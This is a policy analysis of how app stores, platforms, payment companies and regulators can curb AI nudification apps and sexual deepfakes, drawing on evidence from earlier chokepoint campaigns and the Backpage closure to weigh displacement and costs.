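The $3.9 billion is also not Apple's and Google's income, as Sherman (2026) states in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*. The stores keep a commission, usually 15 or 30 percent. If the whole sum passed through their payment systems, they received between $585 million and $1.17 billion, mostly from lawful use. A planner can use the figure to show that the stores profit from apps they should have checked, but not to estimate the size of the nudification market.

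Parental controls reduced access only on Apple's store, where they cut the number of apps the boy could reach from 61 to 24. On Google's store, the account with controls could reach 51 apps and the account without them could reach 47. Both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their own apps, and a developer who hides a nudification feature is unlikely to report it. Apps that the stores removed continued to work on phones that already had them.

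Legal pressure has led companies to remove particular apps. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple delete eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). Apple removed several soon afterwards, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). In each of these episodes, the companies mainly removed apps that others had found and named, and researchers found more a few months later.

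Pressure on the stores can also lead developers to restrict their apps. Two face-swap and video apps that produced nudes in January produced only bikini pictures when the Tech Transparency Project retested them. The Japanese developer of another app, which used Grok to generate images, said he had not known that Grok would undress people, and he tightened his settings. Developers like these have a lawful business to protect, so a warning may be enough to make them change their apps.

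### Apps that change after approval

Other developers set out to deceive the reviewers. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) describes an AI Forensics investigation of an app that Google Play listed as a tool for trying on hairstyles and clothes. People who installed it from its ordinary store page got that tool, but those who arrived through certain adverts on Meta's platforms could instead see a web page, loaded inside the app, that offered to make sexual images.

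Researchers linked 444 apps to the same network by following the settings of related websites. Most were no longer on sale, but 27 were still on Google Play and 21 on the App Store on 11 September 2026. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the researchers traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps after journalists gave it the web addresses, and said the developers had replaced the web content after approval. Google had removed most of those on Google Play before the journalists asked.

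Inspecting an app once, before listing it, can't prevent this. Stores could also retest apps at random. If a store retested 5 percent of its photo apps each month, an app would have a 46 percent chance of being retested within a year. But a reviewer who installs the app from its store page will again see only hairstyles, so reviewers would have to reach it by clicking the advert, as customers do.

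Acting against adverts is therefore much more useful for apps than for websites. Adverts bring only 2.7 percent of visits to the largest websites, but in the app that AI Forensics studied, they also unlocked the hidden feature. Meta has more information about advertisers than about ordinary users, because advertisers pay it, and it can review an advert before showing it. AI Forensics nevertheless identified over 84,000 adverts since January 2026 that fitted the network's pattern. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and barred 209 apps from advertising.

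In November three United States senators asked Apple, Google and Meta to explain these failures. In their letter to the two app stores, quoted in *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) from Senator Ron Wyden's office, they questioned whether the stores can "identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval". Apple had changed its rules a month earlier, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. The changes banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate images and tightened an existing ban on hidden features.

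A rule against hidden features lets Apple expel a developer it catches, but the developer can come back under another company's name. Sharing evidence would help more. If Meta told Apple and Google which apps it had barred from advertising, the stores could check those apps first, and the stores could tell Meta which apps they had removed. A duty on all three to exchange these lists would cost little and would affect few lawful developers, provided each company checked the apps itself before acting.

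### Removing pictures within 48 hours

Social platforms can also act after someone has posted a fake. Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required them to let people report intimate images and to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, passed in April 2026, sets the same deadline.

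A popular picture can do most of its damage within two days. Suppose a picture gets half of its remaining views every 12 hours. Removing it at the 48-hour deadline would prevent 6 percent of the views, while removing it after six hours would prevent 71 percent. The deadline is also counted from the victim's report, which may come days after the picture appeared. Late removal can still help her, because an employer or a new acquaintance might otherwise find the picture years later.

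The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. According to Louk, each violation can cost a platform $53,088. The Act protects a platform that removes material in good faith, even if the material was lawful, but not one that refuses a request. If a platform saw even a 1 percent chance of a penalty for refusing, its expected cost would be $531, far more than it earns from one picture. It therefore has good reason to remove whatever anyone reports, including a news photograph that a politician finds embarrassing.

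Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the duty works. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they refuse or how often they miss the deadline, and it gives victims no right to sue over a refusal. Shortly before the duty took effect, Louk expected much to depend on how the FTC used its powers. A regulator could test compliance itself by having consenting adults post pictures of themselves and then report the pictures from another account.

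State authorities have meanwhile used other laws. Sherman reports that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualised images that Grok made. Those cases concern a company that generated the images, so they will do little to clarify the law for platforms that only carry such images.

### Suing the companies that enable a tool

American platforms have mostly escaped such suits because of section 230, a 1996 law that gives them immunity for what users post. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the law protects a company even if it knows the material is illegal, and other courts have read the law broadly since.

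The Take It Down Act weakens this immunity, though lawyers disagree about how far. Congress placed the Act in section 223 of the same statute, and section 230 expressly does not limit the enforcement of section 223. Louk thinks most commentators conclude from this that a platform can't use the immunity against the FTC. A platform might still use it against a victim who sues, or in a case about pictures nobody had reported. A bill in Congress, the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, would go further by granting immunity only to platforms that take reasonable care to prevent and remove such images.

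Neither reading helps much against a nudification tool, since the removal duty covers pictures that people have posted. In 2025, California made the operators of these tools liable, along with companies that help keep them running. The law presumes that a company is knowingly helping if it receives evidence that a customer runs such a tool and does not stop serving it within 30 days.

This duty applies after notice, which suits hosts and registrars well. Cloudflare does not have to inspect millions of customers, but it can't plead ignorance once a prosecutor has sent it a list. The weakness is the 30-day period, which gives a month's warning to an operator who can move in one day. A prosecutor should therefore send the evidence at the same time to the companies the operator is likely to move to. If a site's home page offers to undress women, a few days would be enough for a host to check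 the claim.

Section 230 bars state claims that treat a company as the publisher of someone else's material, so app stores and hosts may argue that it overrides the California law. Their argument looks weakest where the company did more than carry the material. Apple, for example, sold and placed the adverts that appeared above its search results for "deepfake", and Google's store showed a row of sponsored apps, one of which was advertised as able to undress a real person in an uploaded photo.

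## Placing duties on payment providers and banks

An operator can move a nudification site to a new host within a day, but getting a new card-payment account can take weeks, and losing the old one can cost the operator money already earned.

### How a card payment works

Suppose a man buys $10 of credits from a nudification site with a Visa card. The bank that gave him the card is the issuing bank. The site has an account with another bank, the acquiring bank, which collects card payments for it. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks.

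*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes what happens next. The site passes the card number and price to its acquiring bank, which sends a request across the network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank can check the man's balance, the size of the payment, the country and a code for the merchant's line of business. If it approves the payment, it sets the money aside, and the banks settle later, often within about a day. Many merchants also use a payment processor, a company that does the technical work or signs up small merchants under its own agreement with an acquiring bank.

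Each of these companies can refuse the site. The issuing bank can decline payments, but only from its own cardholders. The processor or acquiring bank can close the merchant's account, which cuts off all the customers who pay through it. The network can fine an acquiring bank that keeps such merchants, or stop it from opening merchant accounts.

An acquiring bank already has a reason to be careful, because it must cover refunds if a merchant disappears. In 2012 an ordinary shop might have paid under 2 percent of its sales in fees, while a high-risk merchant, such as an online pharmacy or pornography site, could pay 10 percent or more. Providers also commonly held back 10 percent of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A site that sold $100,000 of credits a month could therefore have up to $60,000 tied up, and could lose all of it if its account was closed over a complaint.

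### What happened when banks closed accounts

The idea of using payments as a chokepoint came from research on spam. For a study published in 2011, researchers placed 76 card orders over three months with sites that advertised by spam and sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They worked with the bank that had issued their cards to identify the acquiring bank behind each order. Three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam. This is a share of emails rather than sites, so a few heavy spammers could account for much of it.

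Brand owners began to buy from sites that sold counterfeits of their products, trace the acquiring bank and complain to the card network. McCoy and colleagues measured the results over more than two years. They tried to place 676 orders with 40 businesses, each of which ran or supplied many sites, and 429 of the orders succeeded. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints.

Merchant accounts usually went out of use within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what the researchers found when they next tried to buy from a business after one of its accounts went out of use.

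| Next purchase | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints seem to have forced businesses to change banks, but the table has little evidence that they stopped businesses from taking cards altogether. Among accounts used to sell medicines, 13 percent of those that received complaints were followed by no successful purchase, compared with 18 percent of those that did not. For pirated software, the shares were 38 percent and 18 percent, but only 16 software accounts had received complaints, so the difference could be due to chance.

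Sellers' own statements are better evidence that the campaign against pirated software worked. In November 2011, one business told its partners that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and a week later that all the programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the campaign's success to persistence. A large software company had complained about every seller and then about each new account, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to take the sellers on. Complaints about pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were more profitable.

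Sellers also tried to keep investigators out. Fourteen pharmacy businesses telephoned buyers before accepting an order, and some asked for a scan of an identity document. These checks lost sales because real customers disliked them too. One person who advertised for a pharmacy said only about 10 percent of his orders now went through. Other sellers disguised what they sold, and the share of pharmacy payments with a false business code rose from about 10 percent in 2010 to almost 70 percent in the last two months of the study. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* reports that rogue processors later built systems to block test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

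Two software sellers kept their banks by removing the products of the company that had complained. A nudification site could not do this because it has only one product. But no brand owner would pursue it, and a victim seldom knows which site made her picture. A regulator or prosecutor would therefore have to make the test purchases, at perhaps a few tens of dollars each, and repeat them whenever a site opened a new account.

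### The agreement on cigarettes

American authorities tried a broader ban in 2005. Many websites were selling cigarettes without collecting tax or checking buyers' ages. In March the major card companies and PayPal agreed with state attorneys general and a federal agency to stop processing payments for these websites. Private delivery companies made a similar agreement in October.

Ribisl, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of State and Federal Government Agreements*, checked hundreds of these sites each January. The share that advertised payment by card or PayPal fell from 99.2 percent just before the ban to 37.4 percent a year later. Over the same period, the share that took cheques or money orders, which the agreement did not cover, rose from 36.4 to 78.3 percent. More sites closed than in earlier years, but even more opened, so the total rose from 664 to 762 before falling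 to 497 in 2007.

Visits to the most popular sites fell much further. The 50 leading sites averaged about 36,000 monthly visitors each before the card ban and about 11,000 seven months later, adjusted for the growth of internet use. Traffic fell at nearly all of them, including those that stayed open.

The trade as a whole probably fell less than visits to these sites did. Ribisl and colleagues chose the 50 sites that were most popular in January 2005, two months before the ban. Because 45 percent of sites had closed over the previous year, the most popular sites in any month would tend to lose visitors, some of them to new sites that the researchers did not track. The researchers also measured visits instead of sales. Even so, a drop of more than two thirds within seven months is hard to explain without the ban, and it happened even though customers could still pay by cheque.

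Smokers who bought cartons of cigarettes by cheque could save a good deal in tax. Someone who wants a few dollars' worth of fake pictures has less reason to put up with an inconvenient way of paying, so a card ban might deter more of these customers than it did smokers. The effect depends largely on how inconvenient the alternatives are.

### How nudification sites take money

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue scanned its 181 nudification sites for signs of each payment method.

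| Payment method | Sites with a sign of it |
|---|---|
| Square | 39 |
| Stripe | About 25 |
| Cryptocurrency | 24 |
| PayPal | 20 |
| Visa | 19 |
| Mastercard | 14 |

The scan looked for names, logos and code, and the researchers did not confirm that any of the sites had working accounts with these companies. The count for Square may be too high, because "square" is also an ordinary word on a site about pictures. Only two of the Stripe detections came from its code. Operators also display familiar logos to look trustworthy. A test purchase would show whether an account worked, but the researchers thought it wrong to give the operators money. A card network could make such purchases and close the accounts it found.

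The cryptocurrency count is probably too low, since some sites create a new payment address for every sale, which a scan cannot detect. The researchers also examined 28 sites by hand and found that some "pay by card" buttons led to a company that turned the payment into cryptocurrency. The customer's bank may then see only a purchase of cryptocurrency, even though the checkout page looks ordinary to the customer. One site with over a million visitors a month also recruits people to collect payments through their personal payment app accounts.

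At least four of the 28 sites accept Telegram Stars, the in-app currency of the messaging service Telegram. Many nudification bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments. Users can buy Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores. The stores probably can't tell which bot a customer will spend the Stars on, but Telegram can, so a duty to stop payments to these bots should fall on Telegram.

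These methods make the older evidence a weaker guide to what a card ban would do now. McCoy and colleagues report that when sellers of pirated software lost their card accounts in 2011 and 2012, some tried PayPal or Bitcoin without success. Cryptocurrency is now more familiar, and many nudification sites seem to prefer it. A card ban would still make it harder for a 15-year-old to buy credits on impulse, but it would probably hurt operators less than losing card accounts hurt the software sellers. To have a similar effect, a ban would also have to cover the companies that convert card payments and the apps that carry payments between individuals.

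The websites' revenue is uncertain. Louk puts it at $36 million a year for each site, whereas Ding and colleagues give about the same sum for all of them combined. The combined figure is far more plausible, because if each of the 181 sites earned $36 million, they would take in $6.5 billion a year, or more than $13 a month from every visitor, although most visitors can get a picture free. A combined $36 million is about 7 cents a month per visitor. At that total, payment companies charging even a 10 percent fee would earn only $3.6 million a year from the whole business, so they would lose little by refusing it.

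### Pressure without a legal duty

In August 2025, a coalition of US state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay to "be more aggressive" in cutting off sites and tools that create or distribute intimate deepfakes. Payment Expert's *US Attorneys General press payments firms to act on AI image monetisation* reports that the coalition also asked each company to explain its current checks and to look for such merchants without waiting for complaints.

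In the letter, the attorneys general relied on the payment companies' own terms, which already prohibit unlawful sales. The letter created no new legal duty, and the Take It Down Act's removal rules do not apply to payment companies. The attorneys general pointed out that payment companies had withdrawn from harmful sites before. In 2020, for example, Visa and Mastercard took action over Pornhub, a large pornography site.

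Three months before the letter, payment companies had shown what such pressure could achieve. Civitai, the largest site for sharing AI image models, had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). The site sold a currency called Buzz, at 1,000 to the dollar, which users could spend on generating images or offer as a reward to anyone who made what they wanted. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 (6.7 percent) concerned real people.

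In May 2025 Civitai restricted some sexual content and depictions of real people at the request of its payment processor, but the processor stopped serving the site anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai expected to lose card payments on 23 May. According to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), the processor withdrew a day earlier without warning.

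Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, told LA Weekly that the company's payment processor did not want to support platforms that allowed any AI-generated explicit content. He planned to keep the content and move to a processor that specializes in high-risk merchants. That week Civitai also banned all AI models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* quotes Civitai's explanation that specialist payment companies required the ban before they would continue talks. Civitai also cited new American and European laws, so payment companies were not the only cause.

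Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai, soon restricted pornographic content and depictions of celebrities. It blamed payment processors and called the change temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) surveyed such sites that autumn and found that Tensor.Art was still moderating sexual content, while Civitai remained by far the most prominent source of models made for it. Payment companies had therefore got Civitai to give up models of real people but not sexual content in general.

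### Where the models of real people went

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai before the ban and found that 33,804 (15 percent) carried a label for real people. When Civitai announced the ban, users organised to save these files.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users copied more than 5,000 of the files to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. That is about 15 percent of the number in the survey, although the counts cover different dates and may define the files differently. Others may be on a separate website that, according to Kamachee and colleagues, archives Civitai's models to evade moderation.

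The ban therefore seems to have removed most of these files from the places newcomers would look first, at least for a time. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer fakes as a result.

Civitai could have limited the copying by disabling downloads before it announced the ban. Payment companies could also have asked other model-sharing sites to adopt the same rule at the same time, as the software company did when it complained about every seller at once. In 2026, Hugging Face still hosted tools capable of making sexual deepfakes, according to an AI Forensics study described in Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

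### Fakes that nobody pays for

Some of this activity involves no money, so payment companies have no service to withdraw. On the message board 4chan, volunteers digitally undress women in photographs that other users post, typically with free software on their own computers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that other users call these volunteers "wizards", and that some of the volunteers say they do it for the admiration.

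These volunteers also target women who are not famous. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined fakes on 4chan and found that 56 percent of the people in them, and 60 percent of those in videos, were not celebrities. Cutting off paid tools would therefore still leave ordinary women exposed to this abuse, and some former customers might ask volunteers instead.

Payment companies can affect even people who use only the free pictures on commercial sites. A man who wants one fake picture of a coworker may never pay, but the operator offers free pictures to attract paying customers, whose money covers the cost of running the site. If those customers could no longer pay, the operator would have to cut back the free pictures or close, though only after losing enough revenue to notice.

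### Lawful sexual content and the right to appeal

Payment companies find it easier to refuse all sexual content than to work out which pictures show real people without their consent. Civitai's requests show that such a rule can miss most requests about real people while blocking many others. Using the site's own ratings, Ghosh and colleagues classed 2,095 requests as adult because their sample images were at least partly nude or otherwise unsuitable for general viewing. They identified only 24 of these as requests about real people. The other 299 requests about real people came with milder samples.

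A rule against adult requests would thus have blocked 86 other requests for each deepfake request it caught, and it would have missed 93 percent of the deepfake requests. These figures are rough because the researchers searched only the text of the adult requests for deepfakes and may have missed some. Many of the 299 may also not have been meant for sexual use, and some of the 86 may have been unlawful for other reasons. Still, a rule against real people's likenesses is clearly better targeted, even though it also catches lawful satire and pictures that people make of themselves.

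A wrongful refusal also does more damage in payments than in most other services, because a site that loses both Visa and Mastercard can't switch to a third network of similar reach. Civitai changed its rules to keep its processor but still lost it a day early. A smaller business, such as an artist who sells drawings of fictional adults, might not survive a few weeks without card payments. Payment companies have little reason to judge such cases carefully, since they lose only a small fee if they refuse a lawful merchant.

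Informal pressure makes it harder for merchants to contest losing their accounts. A merchant can go to court if a regulator orders a bank to close the merchant's account, but if attorneys general merely urge payment companies to do more, there is no order to challenge, and the company can point to its contract. American regulators have already faced criticism over Operation Choke Point, in which they seemed to press banks and processors to drop certain kinds of merchant.

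A narrow legal duty would be fairer than a broad request. It could require payment companies to drop a merchant once a public body had shown, with a test purchase, that the merchant's service makes nude images of real people without checking consent. The merchant would receive the evidence and could appeal to someone outside the payment company. If a site openly advertises undressing, the payment company could stop payments at once and hold the money until the appeal was over. A general platform could have a few weeks to fix the problem before being dropped.

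### When the payment is the harm

The harm in a scam is the payment, so a bank that stops it prevents the whole loss. If a caller with a cloned voice persuades a woman to send £5,000 to her "son", her bank sees the transfer and may have a few minutes or hours to question it. The receiving bank has information that hers lacks, such as that the account is a week old and passes on all the money it receives.

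Banks had limited reason to use this information while victims bore much of the loss. Because the victim had made the transfer herself, her bank could argue that it had only followed her instructions. On 7 October 2024 Britain's Payment Systems Regulator made reimbursement compulsory for most transfers of this kind between British accounts. The victim's bank must normally repay her within five working days, up to £85,000. It can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable. The sending and receiving banks each bear half the cost.

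Splitting the cost of refunds equally gives both banks a reason to look for scams, but only half as strong a reason as bearing the full loss would. Suppose better checks at the sending bank would cost £1.2 million a year and prevent £2 million of losses. The bank would not pay for these worthwhile checks because it would save only £1 million in refunds. If one bank had to bear the whole loss, it would have enough reason to pay for such checks, but the other bank would have no reason to act.

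The rule seems to have increased refunds. In its first three months, banks returned about 86 percent of the money in claims the rule covered, compared with about two thirds of losses to such scams in 2023. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's effect, because the 86 percent figure leaves out claims that did not qualify.

There is no similar sign of a fall in losses. The banking industry reports that victims lost about £460 million in 2023 and £450 million in 2024 to scams that tricked them into transferring money, with or without AI. The rule applied for only the last twelve weeks of 2024. In the first half of 2025, victims lost about £257 million, about 12 percent more than in the first half of 2024. Losses might have risen faster without the rule, but these totals cannot show that. Refunds also don't deter scammers, who keep the money whether the victim or her bank bears the loss.

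The rule also leaves a gap that matters for investment scams. It does not cover card payments or transfers abroad, and it generally does not cover a victim who moves money to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange before sending it to the scammer. Scammers who already ask for cryptocurrency can therefore continue as before, and others have a reason to start asking for it. Extending the duty to exchanges would close part of this gap, since an exchange can see when a new customer buys a large amount and sends it straight to an address that earlier victims have reported.

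## Measuring the results and dividing the budget

Britain's reimbursement rule looks successful when judged by how much money banks returned, but not when judged by how much scammers took. Whether actions against intimate fakes look successful also depends on the measure. An agency that picks a flattering measure may keep funding actions that achieve little.

### Choosing an outcome close to the victim

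An agency can count the sites it closed, the visits to all such sites, the pictures people made, the pictures they shared, or the people those pictures harmed. The earlier counts in this list are cheaper, but the later ones measure the harm more directly. San Francisco's suit took most of its 16 targets offline but did not shrink the market, so a count of closed sites would have been misleading.

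Website visits are the easiest measure of the wider market to obtain, because analytics companies estimate them every month. But they include people who upload nothing and exclude the use of bots in messaging apps, so customers who switch to a bot appear to have stopped.

The number of crimes police record depends on how hard they look for them. In American data on sex trafficking, a nationwide FBI operation in October 2017 pushed that month's recorded cases more than six standard deviations above the average, presumably without any rise in trafficking (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022, *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*). Anyone who used that month as a baseline would have found a steep fall afterwards, whatever the government did next.

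Victim surveys do not depend on the police, but they need very large samples. Suppose 1 percent of people learn in a given year that someone has made a fake of them, and a new law cuts this to 0.8 percent. Surveys of 10,000 people would find about 100 victims before the law and 80 after it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

A survey can also fail to reach the people an action affects most. For *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf (2020) asked sex workers how they had fared since the American government closed Backpage, a site for sex adverts. They recruited 98 people through online communities, so anyone who had lost internet access could not answer. They point out that their respondents still had access and do not represent all sex workers.

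Each measure has its own fault, so an evaluator should use at least two. A fall in visits is more convincing if victims also ask platforms to remove fewer pictures. Visits can fall because people switch to bots, and requests can fall because victims lose faith in the removal process, but neither of these changes would distort both measures.

### Comparing with places the action did not reach

A baseline should cover at least a year, because offences among pupils probably rise and fall with school terms. The evaluator also needs a country or service that the action did not affect, to show what would have happened without it.

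The European ban on nudification tools allows such a comparison. The ten most-visited sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and about 32 million from elsewhere. If visits from the EU fell by 30 percent over the next year and visits from elsewhere fell by 10 percent, about 20 percentage points of the EU decline could be attributed to the ban.

Virtual private networks can distort this comparison because they can make a German user appear to be in Canada. If a tenth of the EU's visits moved to addresses outside the EU, recorded visits from the EU would fall by 10 percent and those from elsewhere would rise by 2 percent. The ban would then appear to have cut use by 12 percent, even though nobody had stopped.

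Some actions affect a whole country at once, leaving no untouched region to compare against. Zeng and colleagues faced this problem when two American sites for sex adverts closed within two weeks of each other. They compared 153 cities by how many adverts per 100,000 residents each had carried on those sites. Any effect of the closures should have been largest in the cities that had used the sites most.

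They also ran two checks that an evaluator of a deepfake law could copy. The first found that heavy-use and light-use cities had followed similar trends before the closures. The second found that the method could detect a change that had clearly happened, the growth of adverts on rival sites. Without the second check, a finding of no effect might only mean that the method was too weak to find one.

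### Subtracting the activity that moves

Suppose an action stops 1 million images a month, but after three months 60 percent of the activity has moved to other tools. The action prevents 3 million images in the first three months and 400,000 in each of the next nine, or 6.6 million over the year. An agency that ignored displacement would report 12 million, nearly twice as many.

| Displacement after three months | Images prevented in year one | Images prevented in year two |
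|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 million | 12.0 million |
| 30% | 9.3 million | 8.4 million |
| 60% | 6.6 million | 4.8 million |
| 90% | 3.9 million | 1.2 million |
| 120% | 1.2 million | −2.4 million |

Displacement can exceed 100 percent if people learn from news of a closure that such tools exist. An evaluator who stopped measuring after three months could not tell any of these rows apart.

The first year's reduction also depends on how quickly the move happens. If the same 60 percent moved after two weeks, the reduction would be 5.1 million. At 90 percent displacement, more than three quarters of the first year's benefit comes from the initial interruption, so it is worth paying to make the interruption longer.

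### Where the users of closed markets went

When police increased patrols at the highest-crime addresses in a city, little if any crime appeared to move to nearby streets. Displacement online should be faster and larger, because an internet user only has to find a new web address, while a street robber who moves has to learn a new area.

Darknet markets, hidden websites that sell mostly drugs, provide the best measurements because their customers pay in Bitcoin and anyone can inspect the record of Bitcoin payments. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) traced users after 24 unexpected closures, some caused by police raids and others by operators who ran off with their customers' money. Total trade recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three days. Five days after a closure, 85 percent of the expected number of returning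 users were trading on another market.

The people who moved were also the most active, having traded about ten times as much at the median as those who did not move. If half of a market's users gave up after a closure, and each of the others had been trading ten times as much as each of those who gave up, the closure would remove half of the users but only 9 percent of the trade. Counting lost users can therefore make a closure look far more effective than it was.

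An evaluator can often predict where users will go. On average, 66 percent of those who moved went to a single rival market, usually the one with the most trade. *The network of online stolen data markets* (2023) finds that sellers' earlier moves between markets predict where they go after a police operation. High-status sellers may be especially worth watching. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* describes how sellers from the closed market Flugsvamp 3.0 rejected its successor and moved to a German-run market. The busiest sellers tended to go first, and others followed. An agency should start measuring the likely destinations, including foreign ones, before it acts.

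The way police close a market can affect how much its sellers lose. Dutch police secretly ran the market Hansa for several weeks before closing it in 2017. In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) found that few of its sellers simply moved to the next market, and that many started again under new identities, giving up the reputations they had built. A seller of made-to-order fakes who depends on good reviews would suffer a similar loss, but a nudification site whose customers pay 50 cents for an instant picture has less reputation to lose.

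Police can also target sellers and leave the market open. Zeng and colleagues cite research finding that action against several darknet drug sellers reduced illegal sales without a matching rise on other sites, whereas closing one or two large markets mostly dispersed the trade.

### The closure of Backpage

The United States ran a large experiment of this kind in 2018. Backpage was the country's dominant site for commercial sex adverts, with $135 million in annual revenue by 2015. Most adverts were for consensual sex work or could pass for it, but a Senate investigation found that the site had knowingly carried adverts for trafficked people, including children. On 23 March 2018 the classified-advert site Craigslist closed its personals section. The Department of Justice seized Backpage on 6 April. Five days later a law called FOSTA removed the immunity under section 230 from sites that knowingly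 assist sex trafficking and created a new crime of running a site that promotes prostitution.

Adverts moved to other sites over several months. For each advert that disappeared from Backpage or Craigslist, Zeng and colleagues estimate that 0.73 extra adverts appeared elsewhere by the seventh month. The average over the whole period after the closures was about 0.4, because fewer adverts had moved in the early months. In the example of 1 million images a month, a planner who used the average would expect the action to prevent about 7.1 million images in its second year. A planner who used the seventh-month rate would expect 3.2 million, and displacement was still growing at that point.

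More than three quarters of the extra adverts went to sites outside the United States. Users could easily find the alternatives, since nearly all of them appeared in Google's top 20 results for searches such as "Backpage alternative site".

Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on any of the four harms they examined. They call these null results precise, but some are estimated more precisely than others. The ranges below are approximate, calculated from their reported standard errors.

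| Outcome | Estimated change | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −33% to +28% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −23% to +20% |
| Rapes | +2.0% | −4% to +8% |

The evidence for displacement is stronger than the evidence on crime. The data make a large change in reported rapes unlikely, but they do not rule out a fall of a quarter in recorded trafficking cases or a 15 percent rise in murders of women. An earlier study attributed a 10 to 17 percent fall in such murders to Craigslist's arrival, so the closures could have reversed that fall without this method detecting it.

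The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, similarly found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that many sites moved overseas, buyers and sellers scattered, and no single site replaced Backpage nationally. GAO also warns that nobody can separate the effect of the seizure from that of the law, because they came only five days apart. A government that wants to learn which of two measures works should introduce them several months apart or in different regions.

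Between 2014 and 2020, prosecutors brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled such sites, but only one under FOSTA's main criminal provision. Officials told GAO that the law was new and that they had succeeded with other statutes. Most of the cases relied on racketeering and money-laundering laws, and the government had seized Backpage before FOSTA took effect. A legislature considering new liability for intermediaries should therefore ask what prosecutors could do with existing law.

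The closure also deprived police of a source of evidence. In a 2019 document, the FBI reported a significant drop in its ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and offenders. Agents knew Backpage well, and the company generally answered legal requests for information, whereas a request to a foreign country can take months or years. Closing a nudification site that ignores the police would not have this effect, but driving users away from a hosted model whose provider keeps logs and reports abuse could, so an agency should copy or preserve the records first.

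### Costs to sex workers

Blunt and Wolf's survey suggests how the closures affected people who advertised for themselves. Of the online respondents, 72.5 percent reported more economic instability since April 2018, and 81 percent had difficulty advertising. Some had used websites to check whether a new client had a history of violence, and some of those services closed too. The 38 street-based sex workers in a companion survey did not feel the same immediate effects, partly because few had relied on online services.

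An organisation that opposed the law ran the survey, which had no comparison group, so these percentages are not estimates of the closures' effects. The results of a later survey are consistent with them. Reason (2024) reports that 88 percent of 344 sex workers who had lost access to an online platform said their income fell as a result. Almost 60 percent of sex workers in the survey could not recover money they had held on such platforms.

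Backpage had also operated in New Zealand, which decriminalised sex work in 2003. Tichenor's *'I've Never Been So Exploited'* describes how the site's closure led many sex workers there to return to the streets or to brothels.

Action against a site that only makes fake nude images of real people would harm few lawful users. Demanding that payment companies drop all sexual content would harm many more, much as the Backpage closure did. An evaluation should report these losses separately from the harm prevented, because a single total would hide who was harmed.

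### Comparing $1 million spent on users and on operators

Suppose an agency can spend $1 million on either 50 cases against individual users, at $20,000 each, or one action against an operator or its host. These costs and the numbers that follow are invented.

The action against the operator stops 1 million images a month, as before, but people never share most of the images they make. If they share one in a hundred, the action stops 10,000 shared images a month. With displacement at a rate d after the first three months, it prevents 30,000 + 90,000 × (1 − d) shared images in the first year. At 60 percent displacement, that is 66,000.

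Each of the 50 users would have shared 40 more pictures that year, so stopping them all prevents only 2,000. Cases against users therefore have to work mainly by deterring other people. If news of each case deters others from sharing 960 pictures, the 50 cases prevent 50,000 in total. The operator action is better at 60 percent displacement, but the cases against users become better at 78 percent.

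| Shared pictures each user case prevents | Displacement at which the answer flips |
|---|---|
| 40 (only the offender's own) | Never |
| 600 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 1,500 | 50% |
| 2,400 | 0% |

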